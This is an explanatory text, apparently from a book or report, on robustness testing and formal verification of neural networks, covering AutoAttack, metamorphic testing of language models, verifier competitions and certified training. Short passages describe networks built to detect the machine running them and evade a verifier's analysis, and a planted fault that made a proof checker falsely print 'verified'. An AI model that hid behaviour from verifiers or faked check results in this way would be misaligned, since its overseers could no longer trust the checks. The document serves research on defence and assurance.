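Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to prevent researchers from overstating a defence's robustness, deliberately or accidentally, by choosing poor attack settings. Two of its four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One increases the usual loss, and the other targets particular wrong labels. The third attack looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. The model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

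*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows why the variety of attacks matters. One face recognition network classified 95.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and 88.8% under Square alone, so a tester who could only send queries to the network might have thought it robust. But the two gradient attacks each cut its accuracy to 0.9%, and no image was classified correctly under all four attacks.

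Talluri recounts that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. RobustBench publishes results for AutoAttack and accepts lower scores from adaptive attacks. Some once-promising defences are at the bottom of its CIFAR-10 list. One classifies 91.03% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy under attack is 0.00%, the same as that of a network with no defence.

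In an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, the best entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images (its clean accuracy) and 73.71% under attack. Its developers used 300 million extra synthetic images. The network that Mądry and colleagues published with their attack method scores 44.04% under attack, so accuracy has improved substantially, but the best network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images when attacked.

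MeanSparse scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, higher than the leading model. It flattens small variations in the network's internal signals, which also removes some of the gradient, much as rounding does. An attack that replaced the flattened part with a smooth approximation lowered the score to 73.10%, below the leading model's.

For ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists another MeanSparse network as RobustBench's most robust. Its accuracy is 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack. An attack fitted to MeanSparse might lower the AutoAttack score too. The leaderboard is also incomplete, since Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a collection of more than a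 billion images.

AutoAttack's scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Talluri cites a later attack that did better on 16 of 20 defended models. A lower bound requires a proof. For one small network with 44.73% clean accuracy, RobustBench lists a proved lower bound of 32.24% and an attack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy on that test lies between the two. For the leading networks, nobody has a lower bound close to the attack score.

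A score also covers only one kind of change. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in a benchmark that Talluri describes. When the attacker could choose the worst type for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. An engineer whose threat model includes rotation or recolouring can't rely on a score for small pixel changes.

### Fog, blur and noise

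In tests with natural changes, the tester doesn't search for the worst case. The usual test is ImageNet-C, introduced in Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It contains photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, at five strengths each. The tester runs the model on all 75 versions of each photograph and averages the errors. This average estimates the model's performance under those conditions and is not an upper bound on it.

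ImageNet-C scores have improved greatly without any defence against attackers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models on a scale where lower is better. ResNet50, an older network, scores 39.3, and the largest DINOv2 model scores 9.6. The smallest DINOv2 model was trained on the same dataset as the largest but scores 28.3, so the amount of data can't be the only reason for the improvement.

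Good results on natural changes are almost no evidence of resistance to attack. In *PRBench* (2025), a network with standard training had 0% accuracy under attack but scored 72% to 97% on measures based on random changes. This is consistent with the linear cat classifier, where random changes mostly cancel out.

Robustness to adversarial changes predicts robustness to noise and fog a little better than the reverse, but still unreliably. A model that is robust to every change within 8/255 must also withstand any noise within that limit, but fog usually changes pixels by much more. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that training on adversarial examples (adversarial training) made networks better at handling fine-grained damage such as noise but worse at handling fog and low contrast.

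Taori, Dave and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), covering 204 networks and 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks and computer-generated blur, rarely carried over to new photographs taken under different conditions. The networks are old by now, but a car maker worried about fog still has to test with real fog, preferably filmed through its own cameras. The toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) has one network built to resist attacks and a different one built to resist the image corruptions in ImageNet-C.

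### When has a model had enough tests?

Programmers often judge a set of tests by the share of code that it runs. Since one input can run nearly all the code of a neural network, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting the network's neurons instead. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number, and a test covers it if that number exceeds a chosen threshold t:

neuron coverage = neurons with output above t for at least one test input / all neurons

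If a set of tests activates 8,000 of 10,000 neurons, neuron coverage is 80%. Later versions of this measure divide each neuron's normal range into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Testers hope to find unusual mistakes by triggering unusual internal activity.

Most evidence is against using neuron coverage to measure how good a test is. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared test images generated with and without a reward for coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected faults, less natural images, and wrong answers skewed towards a few classes. A tester can raise coverage with images that no camera would produce, and a neuron's activity doesn't show whether the final answer is right.

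Testers who can label only some of their images must choose which ones. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022), a study using 32,200 trained networks, confirmed that choosing the inputs the network is least confident about works better than choosing by neuron coverage. Choosing by low confidence would miss errors that the network makes with high confidence, which adversarial examples often cause.

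Situation coverage counts conditions in the outside world instead. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose tables of camera faults in which the factors from everyday use are a misplaced sensor, an impact, contaminants, an obstruction, a scratched lens and the vehicle's dynamic settings. Two of these factors have three levels and the other four have two, which makes 144 combinations. Removing the combinations that make no sense leaves 108. A set of tests that includes 81 of these has 75% coverage.

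One test per row is too few to estimate how often the system fails. A tester would need about 300 runs without a failure in each of the 108 situations, or 32,400 in all, to rule out a failure rate above 1% in each situation. Testing every pair of factor levels together at least once would take fewer tests, but it would miss faults that need three conditions at once. It could take as few as nine tests if all combinations were possible, because the two largest factors have nine pairs of levels between them.

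Shahbeigi and colleagues did not measure whether covering more rows finds more faults, so the evidence for situation coverage is weaker than its intuitive appeal may suggest. Engineers can still use it to choose what to test next, because an empty row identifies an untested situation, such as a scratched lens with an obstruction, while an inactive neuron does not.

### Testing language models with reworded inputs

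To test how sensitive a language model is to changes in wording, a tester can use metamorphic relations, which compare the model's answers for two related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such relations for language tasks from a search of 1,024 papers. LLMORPH, the program it presents, implements 36 of them.

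One relation is that adding spaces to a text shouldn't change the model's answer. In an example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), GPT-4o was given a text stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked to name geological features formed by glaciers using only that information. It correctly answered "unknown". When extra spaces were added to the text, it answered "cirque", which is wrong because the text describes a cirque only as the place where a glacier forms.

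The main experiment ran 561,267 tests on three models. On average, a relation failed in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate at 14%, followed by Llama 3.1 at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. Failure rates differed more between tasks than between models. The rate was 12% for answering questions about a text, but 32% for identifying how two people or things in a text are related. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The worst result came from swapping two names in an unequal relationship, such as parent and child, which should reverse the answer.

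When the researchers checked more than 900 of these failures by hand, 38% were false alarms. The rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Sometimes the alteration had ruined the input, as when a "misspelling" turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases both answers were acceptable, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I, but the program that compared them didn't recognise this. Cho and colleagues call the overall rate comparable to earlier work on language software. That is generous, because 38% exceeds the highest rate in 11 of the 15 earlier studies they list.

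The relations also miss errors that a model makes consistently. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, according to the datasets' labels, and the relation still held in nearly three quarters of those. But in about 11% of all tests, the original answer was right and the relation failed, which revealed an inconsistency that an ordinary accuracy test would not have found.

Test results also vary by chance from run to run. The researchers repeated 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Only 28% failed on all ten runs, and nearly 40% failed on five or fewer. They conclude that this isn't a major concern, but a test that fails less than half the time is awkward to use as a pass-or-fail check. Repeating tests doesn't filter out false alarms either, because failures caused by a ruined input recurred on all ten runs in 46% of cases, compared with 21% for real faults.

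The failure rates are a poor guide to current models, because all three models tested date from 2023 or 2024. Cho and colleagues leave newer models to future work, and *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) still relies on the same results. The rates also describe ordinary variation in wording, not what a determined attacker could achieve, because the alterations were not optimised against the models. The method is easy to transfer. Terragni advises teams to choose five to ten relations for their own system and rerun them whenever the model or prompt changes. A rise in the failure rate is informative despite false alarms, as long as their share of the failures stays about the same.

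### What belongs in a test report

A robust accuracy figure such as 62% means little without the threat model. The test report should give the perturbation budget, the distance measure, what the attacker can see, and whether the attacker knows the defence. It should also identify the exact version of the model and the test images. The margin of error around 62% is about 1.3 points with 5,000 images, as in the usual ImageNet test, but about 3 points with 1,000, which is larger than many of the differences between published models.

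For each attack, the report should give the software version, the number of steps and restarts, and the model's score against that attack alone. It should then give the worst result for each image across all the attacks. The amount of computation shows how hard the tester tried. An attack with 100 steps and 10 restarts on 10,000 images takes up to 10 million gradient calculations. If the attacker can only send queries, the number of queries per image is a more useful measure. A tester whose adaptive attack failed should describe it so that others can try to improve it.

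The report should also include the random seeds, which fix the random choices in training and in the attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that works very well in about half its runs. In the others, the network abruptly loses its resistance to stronger attacks during training. Reporting only one successful run would badly misrepresent the method. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded, scoring 50.45% on average with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Because an average over seeds describes a training method rather than a single network, a company has to test the specific network it puts into use.

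Finally, the tester should save every input that caused a failure, along with the correct answer and the settings that produced it. LLMORPH's results file records the original and altered inputs and the model's answers to both. Engineers can run the saved cases as regression tests, which check that a new version hasn't brought back an old fault. Passing them doesn't show that the new version is robust, because retraining changes the gradients and the old adversarial examples may no longer push the model toward an error, so the tester also has to run the attack again on the new model.

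## What can formal verification prove about a neural network?

Formal verification can prove that no input in a stated set changes a model's answer. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a better attack might still succeed. A verifier, the program that searches for such a proof, may need hours for one network, but its main ideas also work on a network small enough to check by hand.

### A proof by hand

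Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output:

y = 1 − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

Many neural networks use ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose x₁ ranges from 0 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Is y always positive?

Proving local robustness means answering questions of this kind. Let y be the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one, and let the two ranges be the perturbation budget. If y is positive throughout those ranges, no allowed change gives the wrong label the higher score. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such proofs per image, one for each wrong label.

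A million random tests would all give a positive y here, but would leave infinitely many points untested. Interval bound propagation covers all of them by carrying a range through each step of the calculation. The sum x₁ + 6x₂ lies between −6 and 9, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 9. The same holds for the second, and therefore

y ≥ 1 − 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 × 9 = −0.8

This result is inconclusive. It doesn't show that y can be negative, because the calculation allows both ReLUs to reach 9 at once. That can't happen, since the first reaches 9 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1. Interval bounds don't account for both ReLUs depending on the same x₂.

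Cutting the range of x₂ at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 limits this error. Repeating the calculation on each piece gives:

| Range of x₂ | Largest first ReLU | Largest second ReLU | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 9 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The four pieces cover every allowed input, so y is never below 0.1, which proves the property.

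### Tighter bounds and better cuts

Verifiers choose the cuts by a method called branch and bound. The program calculates a bound for the whole region and stops if that bound settles whether the property holds. Otherwise it cuts the region in two and repeats the process on each part, until it has proved the property on every piece or found a point that violates it. In the example, cutting once at x₂ = 0 raises the bound from −0.8 to −0.2, and cutting both halves again raises it to 0.1.

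Interval bounds are sound, meaning that they never prove a false property. They aren't complete on their own, because they can leave a true property undecided. A complete verifier can decide whether any property holds, given enough time.

Better bounds need fewer cuts. Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, so that the links between values survive. If the number z going into a ReLU can range from a negative l to a positive u, the ReLU stays on or below the line

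u × (z − l) / (u − l)

For l = −6 and u = 9, this line is 0.6z + 3.6. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

0.6(x₁ + 6x₂) + 3.6 + 0.6(x₁ − 6x₂) + 3.6 = 1.2x₁ + 7.2

The x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do with interval bounds. The total is at most 10.8, so y ≥ −0.08. This bound is much closer than −0.8 to the true minimum of 0.1, but the verifier still has to cut. One cut at x₂ = 0 raises the bound to exactly 0, just short of a proof, and a second round of cuts completes the proof.

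Cutting the input ranges into pieces works for a network with two or five inputs, but not for one that takes images. Halving the range of each of 3,072 brightness values would create 2^3072 pieces, or about 10^924. For images, verifiers usually branch on the ReLUs instead. The verifier assumes that a particular ReLU's input is positive in one branch and negative in the other. In either branch that ReLU is a straight line, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

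### Exact solvers

Branching on every ReLU gives an exact answer. The example has two ReLUs and so four cases:

- If both inputs to the ReLUs are positive, y = 1 − 0.2x₁, which is at least 0.4.
- If only the first is positive, y = 1 − 0.1(x₁ + 6x₂), which is at least 0.1.
- If only the second is positive, y = 1 − 0.1(x₁ − 6x₂), which is also at least 0.1.
- If neither is positive, x₁ and x₂ are both 0 and y = 1.

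Each case is a linear program, which means finding the minimum of a linear function under linear constraints, and computers can do this quickly. But n ReLUs produce up to 2^n cases, so an exact solver has to avoid examining most of them.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that made verification practical for networks with 300 ReLUs, when earlier specialised tools managed 10 to 20. The test networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

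Reluplex looks for an input that violates the property. It starts by ignoring the rule that relates each ReLU's output to its input, then repairs violations of that rule one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the range of each value, and after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, these ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others. Limiting splits matters because 300 ReLUs have about 10^90 combinations of cases.

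Katz and colleagues proved, for 42 networks, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under the stated conditions. Another property, about distant and slower aircraft, held for 41 networks and remained undecided for four after about 110 hours of computing in total. They also checked local robustness at five points. At one point, the solver found an adversarial example within a perturbation limit of 0.05 and proved that none existed within 0.025.

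### Why no solver is always fast

Katz and colleagues stated that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in their argument. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

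Once the sign of each ReLU's input is fixed as positive or negative, checking for a violation is quick because it requires solving only a single linear program. The hard part is choosing among the possible combinations of signs.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in this class, the proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle into a neural network. The puzzle asks for a true or false value for each of many variables, so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate it:

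1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

This equals 0 if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 1 otherwise. The results for m clauses add up to m only if every clause holds. A few more ReLUs detect inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach m would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

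The theorem concerns the worst case. Trained networks are not disguised logic puzzles, and many of them turn out to be much easier.

### The 2026 competition

The best evidence of what verifiers can do comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance is one question about one network, with a time limit. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers then rescale the points so that each benchmark, a set of related instances, counts equally.

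The main track had 3,373 instances on 467 networks, which ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. These were the results of the top four of 13 tools:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Answers marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |

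The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, and adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. It settled 94% of the instances. Three tools, including the winner, settled all 186 questions about the aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Reluplex had originally taken days to settle some of those questions and had failed to settle others.

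Second place went to Vibecheck, a tool written largely by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the established techniques with a fast branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when NeuralSAT came second of seven ranked tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

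A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about the network with 138 million parameters, which classifies ordinary photographs. The questions covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. But no tool proved anything about three traffic sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters. These networks round their internal signals to +1 or −1. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions about them and left the rest open.

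The people who submit benchmarks choose the questions with current tools in mind, and often simplify the networks so that the tools can read them. The 94% figure therefore does not mean that verifiers can settle 94% of the questions an engineer might ask.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked incorrect. These answers include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so the count overstates how often tools reported a false property as proved. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 answers marked incorrect after a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 came from one benchmark. SobolBox had two, but it reports a property as proved when a thorough search finds no violation, so it is not a true verifier.

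False proofs are also much harder to catch than false counterexamples. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on that input. A bare claim that no violation exists provides no input to test, so the organisers can mark it wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer.

On a competition benchmark of image transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and won full points, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool more than 111. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT had ten answers marked incorrect on other benchmarks, and nobody has shown that its 200 proofs on this one are all correct, though they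 may be.

Some benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as the proof of NP-completeness does. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks rarely find. The only α,β-CROWN answer that the organisers marked incorrect was on this benchmark.

### Proofs about the network that actually runs

A verifier's result can also be correct for the network as a mathematical function but wrong for the program that runs it. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different results.

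Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations on the machine running them, then behave in ways the verifier's analysis doesn't cover. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An ordinary network has no such hidden trigger, and rounding usually changes its output by far less than the 0.1 margin in the worked example. The attack matters most to a buyer who must trust a network from an unknown supplier.

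Companies also round a network's stored weights to save memory, which creates a slightly different network from the one a verifier examined. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs to cover every set of weights within a given range. For changes of up to 0.2% in one layer of a digit classifier, about what rounding to 8 bits causes, its method proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The *NNV3* method does not yet cover rounding during the calculation.

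A more direct approach is to verify the program code, including its arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to complete networks, with known verdicts for testing such tools.

### What proof certificates would add

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving that a mature verifier has no bugs as nearly infeasible, because such tools are large and complex libraries. Instead, the verifier can be made to output a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check.

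The worked example shows what a certificate contains. Consider the case in which only the first ReLU's input is positive. A violation would need y ≤ 0, and therefore x₁ + 6x₂ ≥ 10. The certificate for this case consists of three multipliers, one for each limit:

1 × (x₁ ≤ 3)

6 × (x₂ ≤ 1)

1 × (−x₁ − 6x₂ ≤ −10)

Adding the three lines makes the variables cancel and leaves 0 ≤ 3 + 6 − 10 = −1, which is impossible, so this case contains no violation. However the verifier found the multipliers, the checker only has to confirm that none is negative, that the variables cancel and that the right-hand side is below zero. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out these conditions. A full certificate has a list of multipliers for each branch and a tree showing that the branches cover every case.

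One verifier, Marabou, produces certificates of this kind, and researchers have built a checker for them and proved the checker correct. The main obstacle is the size of the certificates. They grow with the number of splits, which can rise exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a long-term goal for the competition, so for now anyone relying on its 1,982 leading proofs has to trust α,β-CROWN.

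With certificates, it would matter much less whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier, because users would rely on the checker instead. Small mistakes in the checker would still matter. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for general-purpose logic solvers. The project tested its safeguards by planting faults, and one altered checker passed its own formal verification even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The verification had covered the checker's decision but not the printed message. A certificate also leaves the rounding problem unsolved, unless the proof describes the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network.

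### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Bounds on an ordinary network quickly become useless because each layer widens the ranges it receives. Certified training avoids this by including the bounds in the training. An early form used interval bounds to calculate the worst loss that any change within the budget could cause, then adjusted the parameters to reduce it. This produces networks that are easy to verify but often not very accurate.

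Newer methods mix this with adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × interval bound on the loss

The attack underestimates the worst case, and the interval bound overestimates it. A small α gives the network more freedom to fit the data, while a large α makes proofs easier.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained in this way. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved local robustness. For four of the networks the figures are:

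| Data and budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, two thirds of the test images have a proof of robustness. At 8/255, the usual budget for attacks on these images, barely a third do, and the network also misclassifies 43% of unaltered images. Under attack at 8/255, RobustBench's leading network correctly classifies more than twice the certified share, but without a comparable proof.

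Because some images remain undecided, the second row gives only lower bounds on robust accuracy. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the normal network's from 66.04% to 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, and its lower figure in the second row may only mean that it is harder to verify. Kaulen, who supplied these results, concludes that slow verification is becoming a bottleneck for progress in certified training.

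### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not analyse the network's internals, so it works on networks too large for other verifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the best-known version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. This procedure is itself a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original network.

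The guarantee is possible because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the votes can't shift by much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label's true share of the vote is at least p, where p is above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29. The length of a change here is its ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

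Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "stop sign". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 98.9%, so the radius R is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. Even if all 100,000 copies got that label, R would rise only to about 1.9, because a sample of that size can't rule out a very rare wrong label.

The guarantee is probabilistic only because it relies on an estimate of the votes, and there is at most a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample made that estimate too high. If the estimate is right, every attack within the radius fails, not just 99.9% of them. A team that certifies 5,000 images this way should expect up to five false certificates, whereas a sound, bug-free verifier would produce none.

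Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs for a radius of 0.5. This result can't be compared directly with those of certified training, because the radius limits the overall length of the change, while the certified training budget limits the change to each value. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 8/255 gives a change of length 12.2. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of one brightness step per value if all values change equally, but nearly half the full brightness range if only one value changes.

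The method also takes more computation to use, because the network has to run many times for each answer. The user has to train the network on noisy images so that it can recognise the noisy copies. In practice, rounding errors and imperfect random numbers can affect the guarantee.

Some tools offer a different kind of probabilistic guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues include conformal inference, which runs the network on a sample of inputs and calculates a range that should contain the output for a new input with a stated probability. It works for large networks that analyse lung X-rays, where exact methods fail. But the probability applies to inputs drawn at random in the same way as the sample, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so the method suits requirements about natural variation better than requirements about deliberate attacks.

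### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention mechanism multiplies values that all depend on the input and then applies exponentials and division, so two straight lines can't describe these operations exactly, as they can a ReLU.

The image transformers in the 2026 competition show what verification methods can handle. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas language models can have billions. Their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier, and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved local robustness in 123 of 200 instances, each within 100 seconds. The designers had removed the images that simple bounds could already settle, so the share for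 all images would differ.

Describing the set of inputs is a further problem for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try all of them. This argument doesn't apply to a verifier that analyses the model's parameters, but such a verifier still needs a compact description of the allowed texts, such as a grammar.

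A list of permitted substitutes for each word is one workable way to describe the changes an attacker may make to a text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval bounds to train small text classifiers that are provably robust to any combination of these substitutions. The proof covers an enormous number of texts, but it does not cover reordered sentences or substitutes that are not on the list.

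In the competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list. One of the benchmark's tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers rewrote each sentence in various ways, converted the versions to numbers and took the smallest box containing all the results. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

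These proofs concern only the small network. Nobody has proved anything about the language model that produces the numbers, so another rewording of the same question might fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box might also correspond to no sentence. Such a filter could still be useful in front of a chatbot, but its proof doesn't limit what the chatbot writes.

Researchers are trying to extend the methods to larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), which works towards bounds for large GPT-type models. But developers of today's chatbots have no practical way to prove even a simple property over all the prompts a user might type, so they have to rely on testing.

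### How aviation uses proofs

Some of the field's most realistic problems come from aviation, because manufacturers need regulators to approve safety-critical functions. Earlier work on approving collision avoidance systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that simulations alone are not enough for a neural network.

In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a report on their joint study of formal methods. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence that a trained model is robust, but does not require a proof.

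Collins Aerospace also gave the competition three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Maintenance crews could use such estimates to replace parts when they wear out and not on a fixed schedule. The company asks for three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays within limits when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%.
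- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift steadily one way, for instance towards more wear.
- If-then rules: when the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in a stated range too.

The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, and seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. Verifiers can therefore already handle an industrial network of this size and type, but large vision systems for aircraft are much harder to verify.

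A counterexample is often as useful to engineers as a proof. In the collision avoidance study, Reluplex found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the original table. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex also found that 35 networks violated the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The developers examined these failures and judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning for a while.

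## Can fairness be formally verified, and what does a proof leave out?

Individual fairness has the form that a verifier needs, because it names a set of inputs across which the output must not change. To check it for one person x, an engineer lets the protected attributes take every possible value, may let the other attributes vary a little, and asks whether any input in the resulting set gets a different decision:

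S(x) = all x′ with any protected attributes and |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for every other attribute j

With every εⱼ at 0, only the protected attributes can change.

The small network from the hand proof can stand in for a lender's model. It calculates

y = 1 − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

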